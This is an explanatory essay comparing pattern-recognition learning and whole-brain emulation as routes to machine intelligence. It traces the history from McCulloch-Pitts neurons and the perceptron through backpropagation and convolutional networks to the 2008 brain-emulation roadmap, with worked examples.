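# Pattern recognition and whole-brain modelling as routes to machine intelligence

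## The two routes, and the terms needed to compare them

Since the 1940s, researchers have proposed two ways of giving a machine general intelligence, meaning the ability to learn and do well across the range of mental tasks people can do, including unfamiliar ones. One is pattern recognition, in which a program learns from examples a rule that maps inputs, such as images, sounds or text, to outputs, such as labels, predictions or actions. According to the incremental argument, steadily improving these programs can lead to general intelligence. The other is whole-brain modelling, in which people measure a brain and reproduce how it works in a computer. According to the reverse-engineering argument, this can give the computer general intelligence because the human brain already has it. Both routes started with machines such as the perceptron of the 1950s, which learned to classify patterns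 and also served as a rough model of nerve cells.

### Learning a rule from examples

A program of this sort is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Training changes the weights until the function's outputs are close to the correct ones. The simplest case has a single weight, *w*, and multiplies the input by *w*. Suppose the only training example pairs the input 2 with the correct output 6, and *w* starts at 1. The program outputs 2, which is 4 too low. The usual measure of error squares the difference, so the error is (2 − 6)² = 16.

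Gradient descent is the standard way of finding a better weight. It uses the slope of the error, which is how fast the error changes as *w* changes. Here the error is (2*w* − 6)², and calculus gives its slope as 2 × (2*w* − 6) × 2, or −16 when *w* is 1. The minus sign means that raising *w* lowers the error. The program multiplies the slope by a small number, called the learning rate, and subtracts the result from *w*. With a rate of 0.05, the new weight is 1 − 0.05 × (−16) = 1.8. The output rises to 3.6 and the error drops from 16 to 5.76. A second step takes *w* to 2.28 and the error to about 2.07, and further steps approach *w* = 3, where the output is exactly 6. If the rate is too large, the step can overshoot and increase the error, as a rate of 0.3 would here by moving *w* from 1 to 5.8 and raising the error from 16 to 31.36.

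An artificial neural network has many simple units, each of which multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up and passes on a result. Training the network requires the slope of the error with respect to each weight, which backpropagation finds. It carries the error backward through the network to work out how each weight should change (Psychiatric Times, 2026). A language model is a network that learns to predict the next piece of text. *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (Schons, 2025) explains that its weights start out random, an algorithm updates them where the predictions differ from the original text, and the predictions improve as the process grows.

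A program can have a low error on its training examples without having learned the right rule. "Multiply by 3" and "add 4" both turn 2 into 6, and a program that had stored the answer would also give 6. Researchers therefore test programs on cases kept out of training. If the correct output for 5 is 15, "multiply by 3" passes and "add 4", which gives 9, fails. Generalisation means doing well on cases outside the training examples. Test cases usually resemble the training examples, but general intelligence also requires doing well on cases that do not.

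### Neurons, connectomes and brain models

A neuron is a nerve cell. When incoming signals push its voltage past a threshold, it fires a spike, an electrical pulse lasting about a thousandth of a second. The spike travels to synapses, the junctions with other neurons, where it usually releases a chemical that makes the next cell more or less likely to fire. A brain learns through plasticity, which is lasting change in its neurons and synapses. Synapses differ in strength, and the weights of an artificial network play a similar part, but Schons warns that such networks have very little in common with brain tissue. According to Psychiatric Times, a human brain runs on about 20 watts, roughly as much power as a dim light bulb uses.

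A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them. To make one, researchers chemically preserve a dead brain, cut it into sections often tens of nanometres thick, image the sections and trace each cell through the images. The map shows the wiring but not the rate or timing of neurons' firing. Researchers measure those by recording from living animals with electrodes or with microscopes that track fluorescent signs of activity.

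A brain model is any program that computes the activity of simulated neurons, whatever its accuracy. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) calls such a program a "simulation" if it matches a brain's outputs by any means, given the same inputs and starting conditions. It is an "emulation" if it matches those outputs by reproducing the internal causes that produced them, at a stated level of detail.

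The distinction comes from Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap for the field, and they also put it formally. Let a brain's state *x* change from one moment to the next by a rule *f* that depends on its inputs *I*, and let *g* turn the state into outputs:

*x*(*t* + 1) = *f*(*I*, *x*(*t*)), *O*(*t*) = *g*(*x*(*t*))

A program has its own state, rule *F* and output function *G*. It meets a weaker standard if its outputs match the brain's within some tolerance. Emulation requires *F* to equal the brain's rule *f*, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states, so that a cleverly chosen *G* cannot produce the match by itself. No program could meet this standard strictly for long, because a brain is probably chaotic and tiny initial differences would grow. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a softer version, in which the program's errors stay smaller than the brain's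 own noise.

Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on one person's diary. It can reproduce the writer's style and opinions. If asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, it will probably make up a plausible story, whereas an emulation would find the memory or report that there was none. The diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. This is a strong point about copying a particular person, but a weaker one against the incremental argument, because a model trained on the writing of millions of people might handle unfamiliar problems well without any information about the diarist's childhood.

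These authors count a model as covering a "whole brain" if it includes at least 90% of the neurons. This count does not measure accuracy, and their minimum for an emulation also includes a verified connectome, diverse cell types, connections that grow and disappear, and the chemical systems that adjust whole circuits. A model that meets this minimum is still only a candidate, because how well it predicts the real brain has to be measured separately.

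### The incremental argument

1. Much of thinking can be cast as learned prediction.
2. Programs that learn to predict improve with more data, more computing and better algorithms.
3. The gains carry across tasks, including tasks nobody trained the program to do.
4. So steady improvement of pattern recognition can end in general intelligence.

Casting a task as prediction means specifying an input and a correct output. Translation fits this form easily. Noticing that a question is badly posed fits less obviously, but people can write out their reasoning, and a language model can learn to continue such text. The claim that learning to predict is enough for intelligence gains support whenever a program trained only to predict does well on new cases of a task that seemed to need something else. An ability that such programs never acquired, however engineers trained them, would be evidence against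 it. Learning an unfamiliar game from a few minutes' play is an obvious ability to test.

With enough units, some setting of a neural network's weights will approximate almost any function. Brette, in *‘The Brain, In Theory,’ an excerpt*, challenges the universality of neural network models, and asks what it could mean for a brain's synaptic weights to be arbitrarily modifiable, and who or what would modify them. In an artificial network, gradient descent modifies the weights towards a goal that engineers chose, but even if some setting amounts to intelligence, gradient descent will not necessarily find it.

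The claim that the methods improve is the easiest to check. Researchers can train programs of several sizes on varying amounts of data and plot the error on test cases. Error that keeps falling supports the claim, which is weaker if the error levels off while spending rises or if fresh data runs short. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, expected learning methods to be "extendible": whoever reached human-level intelligence by machine learning could soon improve the algorithm, extend the training and get something better. Chalmers did not think this was clearly true of emulation, because beyond a certain point a more accurate copy of a brain is not a more intelligent one, although emulated brains might run faster or in large numbers. The same essay notes that the pioneers of one method after another made optimistic predictions that failed, a warning that applies to both camps.

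The case for pattern recognition depends mostly on the claim that gains in one task carry over to others. Evidence for this would be a program that improves at chemistry, for example, after extra training in another subject. If gains were mostly limited to the material a program was trained on, engineers would have to pay to train each new skill separately.

Even if every premise is true, the conclusion does not strictly follow. What holds for much of thinking may not hold for all of it, and a quantity can keep rising without ever passing a given level, as the sum ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … never passes 1. The argument therefore relies on a trend continuing. Chalmers's evolutionary argument gives it some independent support. Chalmers argues that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have some foresight, should be able to produce it too. An opponent can reply that evolution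 needed enormous luck, or a history too complex for anyone to duplicate.

### The reverse-engineering argument

1. Brains produce general intelligence by physical processes.
2. Reproducing those processes at some level of detail is enough to reproduce the intelligence.
3. People can measure a brain at that level and run the result on a computer.
4. So people can get general intelligence by measuring a brain and reproducing how it works.

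This time the conclusion follows from the premises, so the only doubt is whether the premises are true. Chalmers defends a similar argument. Every other organ of the body appears to be a system of law-governed parts, and the brain seems to be one too. Evidence that something nonphysical acts on neurons would overturn this, but Chalmers sees little such evidence, though he is sympathetic to some forms of dualism. The physicist Roger Penrose accepts that the brain is physical but argues that it relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. Chalmers answers that people could then build a machine that uses those processes. That would still allow artificial intelligence, but not the emulation of a brain on an ordinary computer. The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block object that a perfect emulation might still lack a mind. Their objection matters a great deal for consciousness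 but very little here, where intelligence means what a system can learn and do.

The claim about detail is harder to settle. It depends on what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, which means that small-scale events affect the larger scale only in ways that a simpler description can capture. For example, a programmer can emulate an old computer from its logic operations and ignore the currents in its circuits, but turbulence in a fluid can't be simplified this way. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that whole-brain emulation is infeasible if the brain lacks scale separation. They also cite an experiment in which stimulating individual neurons influenced sensory decisions, so small disturbances can sometimes grow into differences in behaviour. This is a reason to model single neurons, but it doesn't show that a model must include single molecules.

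Milinkovic (2026) takes the opposite view and calls the brain's computation "scale-inseparable". On this view, a brain has no clean division between software and hardware like that of a conventional computer, and its spikes and continuous changes in voltage and chemistry constantly affect one another. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) describes critics of the "neuron doctrine" who think that spikes alone leave out too much of what the brain does. Such objections could mean that a model needs more detail, which would make emulation more demanding, or that nothing short of the full physics would suffice, which would rule emulation out. The evidence so far mostly concerns the first possibility.

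Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) surveyed 312 neuroscientists for *What are memories made of?*, and 70.5% agreed that long-term memory consists mainly of lasting changes in connections and synaptic strengths rather than molecular detail. They did not agree on which features someone would have to read to recover a memory. The median respondent gave a 40% chance that an emulation with an animal's memories could in theory be made from the preserved structure of its brain plus recordings from other members of its species. The median rose to 62% if recordings from the same animal were available. These are expert opinions, and only about one in thirteen of those invited replied.

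Whole-brain modelling also requires measuring a brain and running the model. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a work on AI consciousness, separates the claim that the brain's dynamics are computable in principle from the claim that hardware people can build could compute them. The first might be true even if the second is false. Zanichelli and colleagues report that no method has yet captured single spikes from more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. Wiring is easier to measure because researchers can image dead tissue slowly. Much therefore depends on inferring how neurons behave from how they look and connect, which remains an unsolved problem.

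The best support would be an emulation of a small animal that correctly predicted the animal's responses to disturbances not used to build the model. A failure would be informative only if the data were nearly complete, because a missing measurement can produce the same bad prediction as a wrong choice of detail. The median respondent to the memory survey gave a 50% chance of emulating a worm by about 2045, a mouse by 2065 and a human by 2125.

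### Birds and aeroplanes

Neither argument requires anyone to explain intelligence before building it. Gradient descent finds the weights, and the engineer may be unable to say what each one does. Sandberg and Bostrom think that building an emulation would require a database of the brain's parts and the local rules for how they change, but only a limited understanding of why the parts are arranged as they are.

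The invention of the aeroplane is a favourite comparison in this debate. Ford (2019), comparing it with AI, writes that earlier experimenters imitated birds, while the Wright brothers asked about lift and stability instead of flapping. But the break with flapping came before the Wrights, and Anderson's *The Grand Designers* credits it to George Cayley. At a time when most people assumed that flapping wings must supply both lift and thrust, Cayley launched a glider by hand from a hilltop, using the wing for lift and gravity for propulsion.

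So a machine can do what an animal does by another mechanism, and a program's lack of spikes does not prove that it cannot be intelligent. The Wrights still paid attention to nature. In a 1900 letter, Wilbur Wright wrote that buzzards seemed to recover their balance by twisting their wingtips. Smithsonian Education's *Wing Warping* traces to the brothers' interest in birds their control system, which twisted the ends of the wings in opposite directions. *The Critical Twist* (Callander, 1989) recounts that Orville later said he could think of nothing original they had learned from birds. Wilbur's letter is better evidence because he wrote it before the first powered flight and before the patent suits over who had originated the idea.

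The Wrights' borrowing resembles a middle course between building from scratch and emulation, which Eth (2017) describes in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*. Researchers taking this course would study the brain and copy only certain key features. Eth thinks this requires more conceptual understanding of the brain than emulation does, but less knowledge of its details.

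The analogy cannot show that pattern recognition corresponds to the aeroplane. Flight is easy to test for, and Cayley could work on its ingredients, lift and thrust, separately. Researchers have no agreed list of ingredients for general intelligence. Flight also evolved independently in insects, birds and bats, which suggests that many designs work, whereas human-like intelligence has appeared only once. The analogy doesn't rule out copying either, because a sufficiently exact mechanical buzzard would also fly. The objection to building one would be the expense.

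## 1943 to 2003: Learning machines modelled on nerve cells

Both routes start from the same simplified nerve cell, which a neurophysiologist and a young logician described during the Second World War. McCulloch and Pitts (1943), in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, treated the firing of a neuron as a statement that is either true or false. They made five assumptions:

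1. A neuron either fires or does not.
2. It fires only if a certain fixed number of its synapses are active at about the same moment.
3. The only delay that matters is the delay at a synapse, so time can advance in equal steps.
4. A single active inhibitory synapse prevents the neuron from firing.
5. The wiring never changes.

A neuron with two excitatory inputs computes "A and B" if both must fire to trigger it, and "A or B" if either is enough. If A is excitatory and B is inhibitory, it computes "A and not B". McCulloch and Pitts could combine such neurons into a network for any logical statement about recent inputs, provided the statement is false when no input has fired.

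Their example is an illusion of touch in which a cold object feels hot if held briefly to the skin, but cold if held there for longer. In their network, the "cold" neuron fires if the cold receptor fired on both of the last two steps. The "heat" neuron fires if the heat receptor has just fired, or if the cold receptor fired three steps ago and then stopped. A brief touch therefore registers as heat. The rule also gives a flash of heat when a longer touch ends, which is not part of the illusion. Networks with loops can hold activity indefinitely, which gives them a memory. With a tape and the means to read and write on it, such a network can compute the same numbers as a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer.

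The neurons in McCulloch and Pitts's logic did not change, so learning was the obvious omission. They proved that a loop of these neurons can do the job of a synapse that changes, so their logic could account for learning in theory. But they thought that real brains learn through lasting physical change.

They also made an early and very strong form of the reverse-engineering argument, holding that a full specification of the network would give psychology everything it could achieve. But they saw that many different networks can produce the same behaviour, so nobody can work out a brain's wiring from behaviour alone. Researchers also have to examine the brain itself and know which details matter.

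### The nerve impulse as a set of equations

Physiologists in Cambridge were meanwhile studying how an impulse arises at all. They used the giant nerve fibre of the squid, which is thick enough to take an electrode inside it, and measured the current through its membrane while holding the voltage fixed. Hodgkin and Huxley (1952), in *A Quantitative Description of Membrane Current and Its Application to Conduction*, summed up the results in one main equation:

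*C* d*V*/d*t* = *I* − *g*ₖ*n*⁴(*V* − *V*ₖ) − *g*ₙₐ*m*³*h*(*V* − *V*ₙₐ) − *g*ₗ(*V* − *V*ₗ)

*V* is the membrane's departure from its resting voltage, *C* its capacity to store charge and *I* the total current through it. The three subtracted terms are the currents carried by potassium, by sodium and by a small leak. Each is a conductance (how easily the ions pass) multiplied by the distance of the voltage from the level at which that current would stop. The quantities *n*, *m* and *h* lie between 0 and 1 and change with time. For potassium,

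d*n*/d*t* = *α*(1 − *n*) − *βn*

where the rates *α* and *β* depend on the voltage. One way to picture this is that potassium can cross only where four particles are all in position. If *n* is the proportion in position, the chance that all four are there is *n*⁴. At rest the published formulas give *n* ≈ 0.32, so about 1% of the maximum conductance is available. If the voltage moves 100 millivolts in the direction of an impulse, *n* climbs towards 0.96 in a few milliseconds and the figure rises to about 86%. Sodium reacts faster. Its *m* rises first, sodium rushes in and drives the voltage up, and then *h* falls and shuts the flow off while potassium leaves and brings the voltage back down.

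The constants came from experiments at fixed voltages, so predicting the impulse tested the equations. To find the impulse's speed, Hodgkin and Huxley guessed a value and computed the voltage step by step. A wrong guess sent the voltage towards plus or minus infinity, so they adjusted the guess until the voltage returned to rest. This gave a speed of 18.8 metres per second, compared with 21.2 measured in the same fibre. The equations also reproduced the threshold and the short period after an impulse when the nerve cannot fire again, but they predicted too little exchange of sodium and too much of potassium. Hodgkin and Huxley warned that their picture of particles was probably not what the membrane contains. They kept the fourth power because, although a fifth or sixth might fit better, the improvement was not worth the extra complication.

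The 1943 neuron keeps a nerve cell's threshold, all-or-none impulse and wiring, but leaves out voltage, chemistry and all timing finer than one step. The 1952 equations include the voltage and the currents, but they describe a stretch of fibre without synapses, a network or learning. They also take far more computation. The 1943 neuron needs a count and a comparison at each step, while Hodgkin and Huxley had to advance four linked equations by as little as a hundredth of a millisecond at a time. Brain modellers largely followed Hodgkin and Huxley. According to CellML's *Hodgkin, Huxley, 1952*, almost all later models of ionic currents in excitable tissue, including heart muscle, build on the same form. Builders of learning machines kept the simpler 1943 neuron and let its connections change.

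### The perceptron

The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt thought that symbolic logic was the wrong language for describing brains, whose wiring is partly random and differs between individuals. *The Perceptron* (Rosenblatt, 1958) used probability theory instead. The simplest perceptron has three kinds of units. Sensory units respond to light and send signals to association units through fixed, random connections. Each association unit fires if its excitatory inputs exceed its inhibitory ones by a threshold, and passes its signal to a response unit. Learning changes only the strengths of the connections between association units and response units.

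In most of the 1958 versions, a unit gained strength simply by being active. The rule now associated with the perceptron appears in Rosenblatt (1962), in *Principles of Neurodynamics*. If the answer is right, nothing changes. If it is wrong, the machine adjusts each active connection in the direction that reduces the error. For a response unit with two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, let

*s* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *b*

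The unit outputs 1 if *s* is above zero and 0 otherwise. The bias *b* acts like a weight on an input that is always 1. If the unit outputs 0 when it should output 1, the rule adds 1 to *b* and to the weight of every active input. If it outputs 1 when it should output 0, the rule subtracts 1 from each of them.

Suppose the task is AND, where the correct answer is 1 only for the input (1, 1). All weights start at zero, and the cases come in the order (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0), (1, 1). These are all the corrections:

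| Pass | Input answered wrongly | *s* | Correct answer | New *w*₁, *w*₂, *b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 2 | (0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1, 0, −1 |
| 2 | (1, 1) | 0 | 1 | 2, 1, 0 |
| 3 | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 2, 0, −1 |
| 3 | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1, 0, −2 |
| 3 | (1, 1) | −1 | 1 | 2, 1, −1 |
| 4 | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1, 1, −2 |
| 4 | (1, 1) | 0 | 1 | 2, 2, −1 |
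| 5 | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 2, 1, −2 |

On the sixth pass every answer is right. The weights don't move steadily toward their final values, and a correction for one case often makes the answer to another wrong, so it isn't obvious that the process must eventually stop.

By the convergence theorem, the corrections must eventually stop if any correct set of weights exists. Rosenblatt's own proof is long, but Novikoff (1963) gave a very short one in *On Convergence Proofs for Perceptrons*. Each case becomes a list of numbers, including the constant input 1, with all the signs reversed if the correct answer is 0. Correct weights then give a positive sum on every case, and every correction adds the misclassified case to the weights. If some set of weights of length 1 gives every case a sum of at least *δ*, each correction moves the machine's weights at least *δ* further in that direction, so after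 *n* corrections their length is at least *nδ*. But a correction happens only when the sum is zero or negative, so it raises the squared length by at most *M*, the largest squared length of any case. Therefore *n*²*δ*² ≤ *nM*, and *n* cannot exceed *M*/*δ*². For AND, this limit is 51 corrections, and the run above took ten.

The theorem does not cover cases outside the training set or cases where no correct weights exist. Rosenblatt showed that a perceptron can represent every possible classification if it has one association unit for each possible picture. With 400 on-or-off sensors, it would need 2⁴⁰⁰ units, or more than 10¹²⁰. It would also be unable to generalise, because a new picture would activate only a unit that training had not adjusted.

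### Claims for the machine, and a rival

The Mark I Perceptron had a grid of 400 light sensors. According to Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning*, the New York Times covered it in July 1958 under the headline "Electronic 'Brain' Teaches Itself". Another report in the newspaper that month said the US Navy, which paid for the work, expected a machine that would walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence. A Tulsa newspaper wrote of a Frankenstein monster.

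Rosenblatt later complained that the press had behaved like "a pack of happy bloodhounds", and insisted that a perceptron was "first and foremost a brain model, not an invention for pattern recognition". The complaint is only partly fair, because Rosenblatt (1958) had announced in his laboratory's own magazine that summer that a machine was coming that would be capable of "perceiving, recognizing, and identifying its surroundings without any human training or control". His technical paper was much more careful. In it, he expected the perceptron to fail at relations, such as naming the object to the left of a square, and thought that this would take a system more advanced in principle.

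The rival design at the time was Pandemonium, by the computer scientist Oliver Selfridge. It used many small modules, called demons, that worked in parallel. To recognise a letter, the lowest demons held the image, and those above them each measured one feature, such as a horizontal bar or a closed loop. At the next level, each letter had its own demon, which added up the feature measurements using its own weights. A final demon picked the letter with the highest total. Selfridge (1959) argued in *Pandemonium* that parallel work is often easier and more natural, and that nearly independent modules are easier to modify than a machine whose parts all interact at once. The system could learn by adjusting its weights and by replacing feature demons that contributed little.

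A perceptron's association units take input from random sets of points, so its features are left to chance. A designer chooses Pandemonium's first features, which can greatly reduce training, but only if the designer knows what to look for. According to Oxford University Press's *Pandemonium*, the design later turned out to resemble the brain's in some important ways, although Selfridge had not copied it from anatomy.

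### What one unit cannot do

Exclusive-or means "one or the other but not both", so the correct answer is 1 for (1, 0) and (0, 1) and 0 for the other two cases. A single unit wired straight to the inputs would have to satisfy four inequalities:

- for (0, 0): *b* ≤ 0
- for (1, 0): *w*₁ + *b* > 0
- for (0, 1): *w*₂ + *b* > 0
- for (1, 1): *w*₁ + *w*₂ + *b* ≤ 0

Adding the middle two gives *w*₁ + *w*₂ + 2*b* > 0, or *w*₁ + *w*₂ + *b* > −*b*. Since *b* is zero or negative, −*b* is zero or positive, so *w*₁ + *w*₂ + *b* must be above zero. This contradicts the last inequality, so no weights work, however long the training.

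Rosenblatt had already remarked before 1969 that a system without association units cannot represent every classification, and left the reader to check it. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, mathematicians at MIT, proved a harder result in their book *Perceptrons* (1969). They allowed association units of any kind but limited how many points of the picture each unit could receive input from, and asked which properties of a picture such a machine could detect.

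A perceptron can compute parity, meaning whether the number of black points is odd, only if at least one unit sees the whole picture. Moving the points around does not change the parity, so if some weights work, their average over all rearrangements of the picture works too, and the averaged sum depends only on the number of black points. If no unit sees more than *k* points, that sum is a polynomial of degree at most *k*, so it can change sign at most *k* times. To give the right answer, it must change sign every time the number of black points goes up by one, so *k* must be at least the number of points in the picture. Minsky and Papert also proved that no fixed limit on how many points each unit sees lets perceptrons tell whether a figure is in one piece in pictures of every size. A small perceptron can easily tell triangles from squares, however, as Papert points out in *One AI or Many?*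 (1988).

Many readers took the book as proof that neural networks were a dead end. Papert says it showed "something much less", a serious limitation of networks with one trainable layer, and that more than half of it was about surprising things perceptrons can do. He admits to some hostility, and to annoyance that money was going into what looked like misleading applications. He also concedes that the book wrongly suggested that one-layer networks were the central issue. The book went a little further than that, because it included Minsky and Papert's intuitive judgement that extending the work to several layers would be sterile. They labelled this a judgement, not a theorem, but a reader deciding what to fund could easily miss the difference.

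Olazaran (1996) attributes the reading more to institutions than to mathematics in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*. Symbolic AI, which programs a computer with explicit rules and facts, was then becoming established as the legitimate approach, with its own funding and authority. Researchers had considerable room to interpret the results either way, and Olazaran notes that they rewrote the official history when neural networks revived in the late 1980s. This seems right about the size of the reaction, but the doubters also had a technical case, because in 1969 nobody had a good way to train networks with several layers.

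### Training the hidden layer

Two layers are enough for exclusive-or. One unit computes OR, another computes AND, and an output unit fires if the first is on and the second is off. Learning this from examples is harder. When the output is wrong, the learning procedure has to work out which of the middle units, known as hidden units, caused the error, and the examples don't give correct answers for those units. Rosenblatt wrote a section on "back-propagating" error correction in 1962, but his units switched abruptly between off and on. A small change in a weight usually had no effect on the output, so there was no slope to show which way to adjust the weight.

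Several people worked out the remedy independently. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it famous in 1986, in *Nature*, and in the book *Parallel Distributed Processing*. They used units with a smooth output, *σ*(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*z*)), which rises gradually from 0 to 1 and whose slope is *σ*(1 − *σ*). The network for exclusive-or is then

*h*₁ = *σ*(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *b*₁)

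*h*₂ = *σ*(*w*₃*x*₁ + *w*₄*x*₂ + *b*₂)

*y* = *σ*(*v*₁*h*₁ + *v*₂*h*₂ + *c*)

If *t* is the correct answer, the error is *E* = (*y* − *t*)². The weight *w*₁ affects the error only through *h*₁, which affects it only through *y*. The chain rule of calculus says to multiply the slopes along that path:

∂*E*/∂*w*₁ = 2(*y* − *t*) × *y*(1 − *y*) × *v*₁ × *h*₁(1 − *h*₁) × *x*₁

For example, let *w*₁ to *w*₄ all be 1, with *b*₁ = 0, *b*₂ = −1, *v*₁ = 1, *v*₂ = −1 and *c* = 0. The input (1, 0) gives *h*₁ ≈ 0.731, *h*₂ = 0.5 and *y* ≈ 0.558, where the correct answer is 1. The slope for *w*₁ is −0.885 × 0.247 × 1 × 0.197 × 1, or about −0.043. The same calculation for *w*₃ uses *v*₂, which is negative, and gives about +0.055. Gradient descent therefore raises *w*₁ and lowers *w*₃, and the two hidden units start to do different jobs. Updating all the weights once with a learning rate of 1 raises the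 output from 0.558 to 0.660.

Repeating this over the four cases can lead to weights such as 20 on every input, with *b*₁ = −10, *b*₂ = −30, *v*₁ = 20, *v*₂ = −20 and *c* = −10. The first hidden unit then computes very nearly OR and the second very nearly AND, although nobody specified those functions.

The program saves computation because the slopes share factors. The first two factors are the same for every weight in the example, so the program computes them once and passes the result backward. Finding all the slopes this way takes about as much computation as one or two runs of the network, whereas nudging each weight separately to see the effect would take a run for every weight.

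The method had no convergence theorem, and training can get stuck at a poor set of weights. Training was also slow. Papert notes that the published exclusive-or network needed 2,232 presentations, or 558 rounds of four cases, to learn something a programmer could write down at once. He thought it more useful to ask which tasks such a network learns quickly and which slowly, and that enthusiasts were leaping from toy problems to theories of the whole mind. His criticism was reasonable in 1988, because exclusive-or could show that a hidden layer is trainable but not how the effort grows with the size of the problem.

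Backpropagation also weakened the link to biology. In 1989 Francis Crick, by then a neuroscientist, objected that real neurons have no evident way of sending precise error signals backward along their connections. Engineers could ignore this objection, but it mattered to people who wanted to know how a brain works. They already had a different kind of milestone, a 1986 wiring diagram of a worm's nervous system.

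### From the cat's visual cortex to bank cheques

Another idea borrowed from the brain made the method practical for images. Around 1960 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from single neurons in the visual cortex of anaesthetised cats while showing them bars and edges. Some neurons, which they called simple cells, responded to an edge at one angle in one place, while others, which they called complex cells, responded to an edge at one angle anywhere within a small region. Hubel and Wiesel suggested that a complex cell receives signals from many simple cells that respond to the same angle in slightly different positions.

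In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima published the neocognitron, a program built on this arrangement. It alternates two kinds of layer. In the first, all the units in a group detect the same small pattern, each at a different place in the image. In the second, a unit responds if any of several neighbouring units in that group detects the pattern, so shifting the image slightly changes little. Later layers do the same with combinations of patterns. The neocognitron learned without being given correct answers, by strengthening whichever units already responded most, and it could recognise handwritten digits that were shifted or somewhat distorted.

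Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Laboratories kept the repeated local patterns and trained them by backpropagation, in what is now called a convolutional network. The first hidden layer of their 1989 network had 768 units and nearly 20,000 connections, but units in the same group shared 25 weights, so training had to set only 1,068 numbers in that layer. Having fewer numbers to set makes it harder for a network to memorise its examples. Sharing weights across positions also, in effect, built in the assumption that a stroke is the same wherever it appears.

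They trained it on 7,291 digits from postal codes on American mail and tested it on 2,007 others. It misread 0.14% of the training digits and about 5% of the test digits. When it could reject the hardest 12% of the test digits, it misread 1% of the rest. By 1998 the group had a larger network, LeNet-5, and a standard test of 10,000 digits. LeNet-5 misread 0.95% of them, or 0.8% after extra training on artificially distorted examples. A linear classifier, closely related to a single-layer perceptron, misread 12%. By then, a cheque-reading system built around such networks was processing several million American cheques a day.

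Pattern recognition worked and made money, but few researchers around 2000 saw it as a step towards general intelligence. They had fairly good reasons. Each network did one job. A digit reader couldn't read a sentence, let alone answer a question about it, and learning another task required new labelled examples and often a new design. Minsky's *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961) had listed pattern recognition as one of five parts of the problem, alongside search, learning, planning and induction, and many researchers still saw it as only one part. The most famous machine of the 1990s, IBM's Deep Blue, beat the world chess champion in 1997 by searching enormous numbers of positions and judging them by rules that people had largely written and tuned.

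Neural networks were also losing ground within pattern recognition itself. Support vector machines, which place the boundary between two classes as far as possible from the nearest examples, have a single best solution that a computer can reliably find. On the 1998 digit test, one of them also reached an error rate of 0.8%. *Neurons Spike Back*, a history of the field, describes the symbolic camp as having long "mocked and ostracized" neural networks. By then statisticians had grown less enthusiastic about them too. Patrice Simard and colleagues at Microsoft reported in 2003 that, according to the organisers of a leading conference on neural computation, papers with "neural networks" in the title had been less likely to be accepted. In the same paper, Simard's team cut the error rate on the digit test to 0.4%, using a fairly simple convolutional network and more cleverly distorted examples.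 Opinion did not turn until 2012, when AlexNet, a much larger convolutional network, won a contest in recognising photographs.

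## 2004 to 2014: Plans to reverse-engineer the brain

In the early 2000s the brain was the only known example of general intelligence, and people who wanted to copy it had two different plans. One was to copy its structure by measuring neurons and synapses and solving equations for them on a large computer. The other was to work out how the neocortex, the folded outer sheet of a mammal's brain, learns, and to write a program that learns the same way without reproducing any tissue. The second plan needs far fewer measurements, but it fails if its theory of the cortex is wrong.

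### The 2008 roadmap

The most detailed version of the first plan came from a 2007 workshop in Oxford. Sandberg and Bostrom wrote it up as a roadmap the following year and listed eleven levels of detail for a brain model. Level 1 is ordinary AI, with modules that process information but no neurons. Level 2 contains brain regions, and level 3 contains groups of neurons. Level 4 is the first with individual spiking neurons. Level 5 adds the ion channels, currents and voltages in each part of each cell, much as Hodgkin and Huxley described them for a squid's nerve fibre. Level 6 adds the concentrations of the chemicals that cells use for energy and signalling, and levels 7 to 9 add proteins. The last two levels add single molecules and quantum effects.

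A programmer working at level 1 would have to understand what every part of the brain does. At level 10 the physics is familiar, but the program would have to follow about 10²⁵ molecules. In an informal poll by the organisers, most workshop participants thought levels 4 to 6 would be enough. Two hoped for something simpler, and two thought the first emulations might need level 8 or 9. The rest of the roadmap depends on this poll, which is weak evidence because the respondents had chosen to attend a workshop on emulation.

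Sandberg and Bostrom divided the work into scanning, translation and simulation. For scanning, the workshop settled on blocks of 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres, small enough to show the thinnest branches of a neuron. A human brain, at about 1.4 litres, contains roughly 10²¹ blocks of that size, and storing one byte for each would take a billion terabytes.

Translation turns the images into a model. Software has to trace every cell from one slice to the next, find the synapses, recognise the cell types and then estimate the numbers that go into the equations, such as the strength of each synapse. The last step may not work, because electron microscopes show shapes in fine detail but reveal little chemistry. Sandberg and Bostrom suggested testing it on tissue whose behaviour researchers had already measured, to see whether anyone could deduce that behaviour from the images alone. They thought the retina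 was a promising place to start.

For simulation they multiplied the number of parts by the arithmetic per part and the number of time steps per second. At level 5, 10¹⁵ compartments, 1,000 operations each and 10,000 steps per second make 10²² operations per second. They then extended past trends in the price of computing to find the year in which a million dollars would buy enough of it:

| Level | What the model contains | Operations per second | Year, ordinary computers | Year, supercomputers |
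|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 2023 | 2008 |
| 4 | Individual spiking neurons | 10¹⁸ | 2042 | 2019 |
| 5 | Currents and voltages within each neuron | 10²² | 2068 | 2033 |
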